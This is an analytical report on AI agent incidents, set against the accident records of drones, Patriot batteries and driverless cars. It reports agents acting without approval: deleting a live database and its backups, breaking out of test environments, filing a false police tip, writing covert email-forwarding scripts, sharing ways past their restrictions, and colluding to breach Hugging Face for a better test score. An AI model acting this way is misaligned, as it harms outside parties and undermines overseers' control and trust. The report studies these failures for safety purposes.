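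Drones of this kind crashed much more often than crewed aircraft, though the gap has probably narrowed. A 2003 Pentagon reliability study put the Predator's rate of serious mishaps at about 32 per 100,000 flight hours. In 2012 Bloomberg calculated from Air Force data that the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk together had about 9, against about 3 for the Air Force's whole fleet. The two drone figures cover different aircraft, and the military had meanwhile raised the dollar threshold for its most serious class of accident, so the true improvement was probably smaller than the drop from 32 to 9. The drone crashes killed far fewer people than crashes of crewed aircraft would have, because nobody was on board.

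Estimates of how often people contribute to drone failures depend on the counting method. The Pentagon study assigned each failure to one source, attributing 37% to engines and power, 26% to flight controls and 17% to people. In a medical journal, Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable counted any human contribution and found human factors in about 60% of 221 military drone mishaps from 1994 to 2003. Neither the 17% nor the 60% figure can show whether interaction failures became more common.

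### The Patriot shootdowns

A drone's crew can usually take several minutes over a decision, but the crews of Patriot air defence batteries had far less time during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot uses radar and software to track and classify objects in the air and recommend which to shoot down. In some modes, it fires unless the crew stops it.

On 23 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen aboard. The British inquiry found that the software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The jet's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and could not easily consult anyone because its own communications equipment had not yet arrived. The inquiry judged that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified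 the jet as its path changed. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software, as they would have to in a heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired few missiles. The batteries had roughly nine to engage, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. With 60 or so batteries monitoring the airspace, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually. The board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions.

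More control would help only if the operators had independent information to judge by. A crew that sees the same track and label as the software can disagree with it only on instinct. Someone who approves an agent's commands based on the agent's own description of them is in much the same position, but rarely has to decide as quickly as a crew facing an incoming missile. An agent's deadlines are often artificial, so its operator can remove them by making the agent wait.

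### How far the precedents reach

Spacecraft differ from AI agents in almost every way that affects how often they fail. A space agency builds one or two copies of a spacecraft, rehearses for years and often gets a single attempt. An agent's developer can run thousands of trials in an afternoon, and most failures in those trials do almost no harm. DART's software reset itself every three minutes, so one realistic hour-long test would have exposed the fault. Agent developers have much less excuse than space agencies for missing a fault that occurs so often.

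We can learn little from spaceflight about rare faults, however, because it has never used as many copies of one machine as a popular AI agent can have. Suppose a fault like Remote Agent's appears once in 100,000 tasks. A probe that carries out a few hundred tasks will almost certainly never have it, but a popular agent that completes a million tasks a day will have it about ten times daily. The Patriot batteries similarly made an unlikely error because so many aircraft flew past them.

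The operators of these machines also had far more expertise than most users of agents. Hitomi's controllers were specialists with a simulator, and they still sent unchecked settings on a busy day. Casual users have no simulator and are more tempted to hurry, so they are unlikely to check more carefully.

One practical advantage of agents over all these machines is that their owners can rehearse a shutdown on the real system. A company can cut off an agent's access halfway through a harmless task, see what state it leaves behind and repeat this whenever the settings change. JAXA could have tested Hitomi's new thruster settings only on a simulator or on the satellite itself.

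## Do self-driving cars, which are learned but narrow, follow the industrial pattern?

Driverless taxis cover millions of miles a week, so they can reveal rare faults that spacecraft fly too seldom to show. They are also closer to AI agents than the other machines in the accident record, because learned models recognise the objects around the car, predict what other road users will do and influence much of the driving. Their job is as narrow as a haul truck's, because the company that runs them limits them to one task, one kind of vehicle and certain parts of certain cities.

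Agents differ from industrial machines in that their software is learned and people ask them to do a wider range of things. Driverless cars share only the first difference, so they help to separate the two. If learned software were too unreliable for dangerous work, cars that depend on it should crash more than human drivers do. If they crash less, the range of tasks is more likely to be the bigger problem with agents. The test is imperfect because a professional operator also maps the streets, maintains the cars and employs people to help them remotely, which may explain part of any safety advantage.

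### Fewer crashes, and milder ones

Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, because its competitors publish little or no mileage. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Its researchers use police records to estimate how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

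| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Serious crashes fell more than minor ones, which contradicts the claim that the remaining accidents are more severe. If Waymo's injury crashes had been as severe as human drivers' crashes, about ten of the 183 would have been serious, but three were. Because three is a small number, the true reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even the low end is at least as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

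Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures, but its method has passed peer review, in a paper by its own researchers covering 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports the paper's main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes. The any-injury figure depends on Waymo's assumption that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be roughly 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes.

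The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. For *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 977 incidents in federal reports on several companies' cars. Companies must report bumps that most drivers would ignore, so the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged 78% of the actual crashes too minor. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas.

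The severity results agree with Waymo's. Crashes with no injury were 63% rarer than for human drivers, and crashes with an injury were 81% rarer. The level of injury was unknown in seven of the 64 crashes, but if all the unknown cases in both groups involved injuries, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 75%. The margins of error for the two reductions overlap slightly, so this study alone does not settle whether injury crashes fell by more.

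The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The lower figure covers the whole urban area and includes only what police recorded, whereas Waymo's gives more weight to the busy streets its cars use and adds unreported injuries. Even against the lower figure, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76% below the human rate. Its overall crash rate was 35% lower there and, on a small sample, no lower in Austin.

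As in the driverless mines, part of the benefit comes from having nobody in the vehicle. About half of the 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint, compares federal reports on all driverless operators with a national sample of police reports. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes it compared and 66% of the human-driven ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so by this estimate empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by 82% too.

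Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection from critics, who say that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet, including old cars and distracted drivers, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The effect of such braking seems too small to explain the difference. Waymo estimates that it prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would remove only about an eighth of the total. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo also compared Waymo's cars with recent models over 25 million miles, and found 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

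The critics are right that the average driver is a low standard. Teoh and colleagues note that the human rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it does not make a car "safe". In January 2026 a Waymo travelling at 17 miles an hour struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica during drop-off hours, causing minor injuries. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious around young pedestrians. A careful driver might have slowed to walking pace there, so a comparison with the average driver can't show whether the car was cautious enough.

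There is still too little data to say much about deaths. At the rate Teoh and colleagues measured, human drivers would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so finding none over that distance means little. Over 271 million miles the expected number is about six, and Waymo says it still has too few miles for a separate result on fatal crashes. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* found one death in the federal reports from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car.

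### Other drivers run into them

Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the mix of crash types is different. Over 271 million miles, they had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected of human drivers. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the expected 169. As a result, rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers'.

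When a driverless car and another car collide, the other driver has usually hit the driverless car. In the IIHS study, driverless Waymos ran into the car ahead twice, and other cars ran into them 13 times. Jang finds that driverless cars from all companies were struck about eight times for each time they struck somebody else. For human drivers the ratio is one to one.

Some of these rear-end crashes may be interaction failures, for instance if the cars brake in ways the drivers behind don't expect. Jang finds no sign of this in how the cars were moving when they were hit. More importantly, rear-end crashes are about half as common per mile, and have tripled only as a share of injury crashes, like the interaction failures in the earlier worked example.

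A new kind of interaction failure has appeared, however, between the car and the company's own staff. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how an empty Waymo in Austin stopped one morning in January 2026 for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car's software sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the arms were still extended.

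The car had no broken parts and its software sent the right question at the right moment, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. The safety of an agent that asks for help therefore depends on the answer it gets. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the mistake was common, but the Waymo had already stopped, and the assistant's answer set it moving again.

### Two crashes that ended programmes

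Two older cases show what can go wrong when the operator is weaker. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee assigned to watch the road from the driver's seat was looking at her phone. NTSB investigators found that the software had detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and discarded the record of her movement each time. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

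Much of this is familiar from the older record. The software lacked a requirement, as Schiaparelli's did, and the company relied on a person to watch a machine that seldom required intervention. The changing classification comes from learned perception, since a conventional sensor measures a distance or a temperature and doesn't classify an object as a bicycle or something else.

The second crash involved Cruise, which belonged to General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side collision and pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over was meant to put the car in a safe state, but it was the wrong response with a person underneath. Hitomi's thrusters also damaged the satellite during a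 manoeuvre meant to make it safe.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. California suspended the company's driverless permit within weeks, and NHTSA later penalised it for the incomplete reports. Teoh and colleagues say that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes, although they may not be typical of self-driving car crashes. The Cruise case also shows a weakness in the federal data, since researchers rely on descriptions written by the companies.

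### One release, three thousand cars

Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake in the same week, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. Waymo's school-bus problem began this way. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars had long had a feature that stopped them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused no trouble with school buses until mid-September 2025, when a software release that reached most of the fleet changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on.

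The recall covered all 3,067 cars with the software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. As in the Ariane 5 loss, an old feature became dangerous when something around it changed.

Shared software also let Waymo repair the whole fleet, and it had updated every car by 17 November. But BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's school district listed at least five violations after the fix. In November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The query does not establish why the violations continued, though at least one had a different immediate cause, the remote assistant's wrong answer.

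A second fault appeared on freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use during the period of the IIHS study. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made some changes and lifted the restrictions. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covered 3,871 cars, attributes the fault to the cars either failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo issued another recall in 2026 because its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads.

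These recalls are some evidence that breadth is itself a hazard. Waymo had years of experience with the same kind of learned software, yet new faults appeared when its cars began driving on freeways. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Waymo was also driving many more miles by then, and more miles uncover more faults. But adding freeways expands a taxi's job much less than connecting an assistant to someone's email and bank account expands the assistant's.

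Failures can also coincide when the software has no fault. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. The cars can treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. One assistant can support many cars only if the cars rarely need help at the same time.

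### The owner as monitor and the company as operator

Millions of people own cars with driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Engineers call this Level 2, and a car that needs no driver within set conditions is Level 4. A Level 2 owner has the job Bainbridge described, monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, but without a pilot's training. The owner can use the system on whatever roads the manufacturer allows.

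Regulators have found this arrangement weak. NHTSA concluded in 2024 that Tesla's Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how freely they could use it. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to strengthen the attention checks, but crashes continued, and NHTSA opened a query into the remedy. It later did the same with Waymo's remedy.

The crash rate of assisted cars is unknown. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers and operators to report crashes that happen while automation at Level 2 or above is in use or shortly after, but not how far the cars drive. Most Level 2 reports involve Teslas. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company, while some manufacturers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains. A manufacturer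 that collects less data can therefore appear safer.

The reports on driverless cars are more complete but still hard to use. Jang found that a search for crashes with no operator returned 455 Waymo incidents and one other, because Cruise recorded its driverless cars as having a remote operator and Waymo recorded its own as having none. Towing is also a poor sign of severity. The reports list 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did, because a company may tow a car whose sensor is scratched. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and place, and warn that reading crash descriptions by hand can't continue as fleets grow.

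Unlike a car owner, a driverless taxi company records every trip, so it can find near misses that nobody reported, and it can change or withdraw its whole fleet. Most users of AI agents, like car owners, lack these powers, but a business that runs an agent as a service for its customers could take on a taxi operator's responsibilities.

A company that has those powers may not use them. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that it thought its software fixes were enough. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to stop its cars when it has proof that they are breaking traffic law. Waymo's own decisions have been inconsistent. It restricted freeway driving the day after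 seven cars entered construction lanes, but it kept its cars on Austin's roads during school bus hours while it worked to fix the illegal passing.

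## What accidents have AI agents had so far?

Waymo can calculate its injury crashes per million miles because it records every trip. Nobody can calculate a similar rate for AI agents. Several organisations collect reports of agents that did damage or went beyond their instructions, but almost none of them knows how many tasks agents carried out over the same period.

### Who keeps count

The totals depend mostly on what each organisation counts. By October 2026 the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, according to ITWeb. They include deleted files and databases, intrusions into computer systems, financial transactions, and agents that interfered with their shutdown controls. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tracks reported cases of lost control and counted an average of 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, or about 340 in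 total, according to Hindustan Times.

Two older collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, cover AI systems of every kind and rely on public reports. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) started with their 3,754 combined records and kept 695 to study how interactions between people and agents break down. Because the researchers were looking for these breakdowns, the 695 cases can't show what share of agent accidents are of this kind.

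The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that gathers incidents and hazards from international news. Some of its text is AI-generated, and the resulting entries do not always describe a particular event. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes two general trends, yet it has its own entry, just as a single company's lost database does.

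Security companies, which benefit if customers worry about agents, also keep lists. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes Manifold Security's ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. Enkrypt AI checks each event in its *Agent Incident Registry* against a source and separates real harm from researchers' demonstrations.

The developers' own disclosures are the newest source. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing between July and October 2026, and that about half of them reached an outside party. Its author, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, thinks the true number is over 80.

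The databases and the disclosures cover different stages of an agent's development and use. MIT's *incident overview*, which uses a language model to classify incidents in the AI Incident Database, places only 2% of them before deployment. It also classifies about half of all incidents as intentional, so many of them are misuse, not accidents.

Few records contain enough detail to explain an accident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public reports leave out the agent's chain of thought and browsing history, which may be sensitive. In Manifold's ledger, 24% of the incidents have a fully disclosed root cause and 12% have the exact model and version listed. An investigator who didn't know which model was involved could hardly warn its other users. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) adds that the general databases do not require contributors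 to record how an agent failed.

Exposure figures are even rarer. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, reports that one laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. If the incidents were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from one in 64,000 to one in 11,000. This range covers only the incidents that the laboratory found.

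### Two accidents in ordinary use

In April 2026, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* gives founder Jeremy Crane's account. He was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found a mismatch in login credentials, tried to fix it without asking, and deleted the database. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

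PocketOS lacked two barriers. The agent had permission to delete live data, and the same action could also delete the backups. ITPro's *Agent 009… the nine-second warning* stresses the backup problem, though its author works for Commvault, which sells backup systems. DART's collision avoidance failed in a similar way, because it relied on the navigation software that had already gone wrong.

Most of the evidence in this case comes from Crane's account and the agent's explanation of its own actions. That explanation is generated text, like the Replit agent's claim that it had "panicked". Some developers replied that user error could not be ruled out.

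Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, another list kept by a software vendor, describes an accident at Meta. An engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a question from a company forum, and the agent posted its answer there without approval. Another employee followed the advice, which led to a data breach in systems holding sensitive company information. A permission setting could have stopped the post, but the breach happened only because a colleague trusted the advice.

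### Accidents in training and testing

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026, all in security tests that were meant to be isolated. According to Hindustan Times, an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on an outside system after its attempts to abort had failed. Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before it stopped. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed.

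TechRadar reports that the test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. A user can mistake a live system for a test copy, but here the people running the test made that mistake and passed it on to the models in their instructions.

Google had the same kind of failure in May. Tribune Online reports that a misconfigured test environment let a Gemini model reach the internet, where it entered the systems of three real companies. Google took about four months to confirm it. In July, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reportedly breached an outside service from a misconfigured test.

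In June an OpenAI research agent accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and OpenAI told the government 84 days later. Tribune Online writes only that the agent accessed the portal, but Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* writes that agents "broke into" an Australian government website. A software limit on which sites the agent could reach would have prevented the access in either case.

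Other agents did things that a person would have recognised as wrong but that no software blocked:

- An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false anonymous tip about a homicide in July. Nobody noticed for 72 days.
- An Anthropic model submitted 19 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in August, after submitting one in May.
- OpenAI agents left about 18,000 messages on a German programmers' wiki, according to Khaleej Times' *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026). They exchanged answers to test questions and advice on getting past their restrictions.
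- An OpenAI agent published a secret access key while trying to obtain another team's work.

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent, after its context was reset, had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, and no email left the system. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection, which is text planted by an attacker to take control of an agent. If so, a protective measure caused the hazard, as Hitomi's safe mode did. It is unclear what stopped the agent from running the scripts, so we can learn little from the case about whether any barrier would have held.

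### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real online projects and people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but these counts can be used to compare the models only if each had a similar number of runs.

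In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and Eurasia Review reports that the investigators found no resulting harm.

Ten in 122 is 8%, but this figure doesn't measure how often commercial agents misbehave. The institute deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to see the most the models could do. It also chose a task that involved attacking computer systems.

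The laboratory's six incidents in 141,006 evaluations give a rate almost 2,000 times lower. The two rates cover different models, tasks and safeguards, and perhaps different definitions of an incident. An analyst who cited only one could make agents look alarming or nearly harmless.

The tests revealed weaknesses in the institute's own barriers. By October the institute had described further network isolation, live monitoring and safer test designs, and acknowledged that no single layer of protection was enough.

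### What counts as a control incident

Most of these events injured nobody, so an ordinary accident register would leave them out. On 16 October 2026, the US agencies for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA) published voluntary practices that define control incidents broadly enough to include many of them. The document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, uses "super intelligence" (SI) where most people would write "AI", following an order from President Trump.

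A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies, controls or measures may be explicit or implicit, but they must define the scope of the task or protect human oversight. An event can be a control incident even if it harms no one and affects no outsiders. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

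"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. Suppose an AI travel agent reads a web page with hidden instructions to send the user's passport number to a stranger, and it does so. Under the document's definition, that action is instructed because an attacker directed it. If the agent sent the number to a hotel that had not asked for it, with no hidden instructions to do so, that could be a control incident.

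The agencies also distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's systems. But an agent could also cause a control incident without breaking into anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a machine without authority.

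Applying the definition takes judgement. Crane's agent breached an implicit limit, since few people expect a routine task to end with a deleted database. The November email scripts seem closer to a near miss, because the agent never ran them. BeyondTrust objects that investigators often don't know at first whether an attacker was behind an action, and have only the account used, its permissions and a log. The agencies also leave severity scores to future work, so two laboratories could apply the same definition and report very different numbers.

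Even so, counting breaches instead of injuries, as air traffic controllers do, could reveal a trend before a disaster does. NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to share near misses with the government, according to the Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices mainly address organizations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them. A small business like PocketOS probably doesn't file such reports.

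### Rare, grave or about interaction?

The table sorts ten of these cases. It treats Anthropic's four test incidents as one case, because they had the same basic cause.

| Case | Worst reported outcome | Limit that could have prevented it | Interaction failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Lost data, 30-hour outage | No permission to delete, separate backups | Disputed |
| Anthropic's tests | Deleted records, malicious package installed | Working isolation | Partly |
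| Google's test | Entry to three companies' systems | Working isolation | No |
| Medicare portal | Unauthorised access | Approved sites only | No |
| Police tip | False report | Approval before sending | No |
| Visa forms | Unwanted applications | Approval before sending | No |
| British test | Malicious code offered and refused | Working isolation | No |
| German wiki | 18,000 unwanted messages | Working isolation | Yes, between agents |
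| Meta forum | Data breach | Approval before posting | Yes |
| Email scripts | None | Unclear | No |

None of the ten cases clearly fits all three claims. A single case can't show whether accidents are rare, and the record as a whole has almost no exposure figures. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's count of 11.3 incidents a day was 8% above its previous peak of 10.5 in March. If the number of tasks agents performed grew by more than 8% in between, incidents per task fell. The companies that run agents could check this because they know how many tasks their agents perform, but others could check only if the companies published both their task and incident counts.

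None of the ten cases involved a reported injury or death, so none is grave by the standards of aviation or mining. Three did real damage: PocketOS, Anthropic's tests and the Meta forum post. The record could include fatal car crashes under a broader definition of an agent, such as Enkrypt AI's, which covers systems that drive.

Two of the ten, the Meta post and the German wiki, are clearly interaction failures between people and machines. Including Anthropic's misunderstanding with its partner and the possible user error at PocketOS brings the number to four. Counting every misconfigured test would raise it further.

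Eight of the ten, all except the Meta post and the email scripts, look more like early factory accidents such as the 1984 die-casting death, in which no adequate guard separated the machine from what it could harm. Missing guards are a more encouraging explanation than mysterious behaviour, because engineers know how to restrict permissions and keep backups separate.

But "a limit could have prevented it" is an easy test to pass, because someone who looks for missing guards will find them in most accidents. The eight cases also differ. PocketOS had left the agent's access too broad, whereas Anthropic and Google wrongly thought their tests were isolated. A factory would treat a missing fence and a disconnected interlock as separate problems, since adding fences doesn't fix the interlock.

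### What the press and the laboratories leave out

Journalists choose events that make a good story, such as a company's database vanishing in nine seconds. A user who loses an afternoon's work to an agent rarely makes the news, so the record probably contains too few mild accidents. If agents caused 10,000 mild accidents and 10 severe ones, and the press reported 1% of the mild ones and half of the severe ones, the public record would contain 100 mild accidents and 5 severe ones. Severe accidents would appear to make up about 5% of the total instead of 0.1%.

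The laboratories' disclosures are skewed in a different way. Laboratories log their tests in detail and test their most capable models with fewer safeguards, so they report many break-ins and few of the mundane mistakes that customers encounter. They also decide what to publish. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, drew public attention to the German wiki, although OpenAI said it had mentioned such incidents in a recent report. Digital Trends relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that developers and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of episodes, many of them undisclosed. Some are ordinary safety tests, so that number can't be compared with the 30 in Vienna.

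The counts also use different units. OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms, which one register might list as a single incident and another as 53. The British tests produced 10 incidents if the unit is a run and 19 if it is an action.

Reports also arrive late. In Manifold's ledger, the median time from an agent's first harmful action to the company's disclosure is 70 days. A chart of incidents by month would therefore tend to show a drop in the latest two or three months even if agents were failing as often as before.

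## Which agent failures have no counterpart in the accident record?

Most recorded agent accidents involved a missing or broken guard, so the obvious remedy is more guards. Safety engineers call this layered protection, which means putting several barriers between a hazard and the people it could hurt, so that if one fails the next may still work. A refinery vessel, for example, may have a pressure controller, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve.

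The method assumes that the hazard does not look for gaps in the barriers. Steam, for example, presses on the whole vessel and does not adapt when a valve holds. Williams (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, a thesis that applies accident theory to AI, describes the usual model of layered protection, in which each barrier is a slice of Swiss cheese. In this model, the hazard does not steer towards the holes, which move and change shape over time. An accident happens when they line up.

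### The arithmetic of barriers

Suppose three barriers each miss one dangerous event in ten. If their misses are independent, all three miss one event in 1,000 (0.1³). If they all miss the same events, one in ten gets through, and the second and third barriers add no protection.

Real barriers usually fall somewhere between fully independent and fully overlapping. Engineers who follow IEC 61508, a safety standard used in chemical plants, can estimate the overlap with a "beta factor", the share of a barrier's failures whose cause also disables the others. If each of three barriers misses one event in ten and the beta factor is also one in ten, together they miss about 1.1% of events (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³). That is about eleven times the 0.1% they would miss if their failures were independent.

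Repeated attempts change the result more. If a system has a 10% chance of getting past each of three independent barriers, its chance of getting past all three at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. This assumes that every attempt starts from the beginning. If the system keeps its progress and has to beat only one barrier at a time, it needs about 30 attempts on average instead of 1,000.

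| How the event meets the three barriers | Chance that it gets past them all |
|---|---|
| Once, with unrelated gaps | 0.1% |
| Once, with one miss in ten from a shared cause | 1.1% |
| Once, with gaps that coincide | 10% |
| 100 attempts, unrelated gaps, starting over each time | 9.5% |
| 100 attempts, unrelated gaps, keeping each gain | 99.8% |

These figures count only distinct attempts. A program that blocks payments above $500 will block a $600 payment on the hundredth try as surely as on the first. The arithmetic applies to barriers that rely on judgement, such as a classifier or a tired person, and to complicated software with undiscovered flaws.

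Retrying also makes an agent easier to detect. An alarm that detects only one failed attempt in 100 still has a 63% chance of going off at least once during 100 failures. The alarm helps only if somebody then stops the system.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The test used a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to see the models' full ability, but it had intended every agent to work alone and without internet access.

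Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

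The intrusion into Hugging Face's live systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and reached limited internal data.

The agents' apparent motive was a better test score. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved exercise was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

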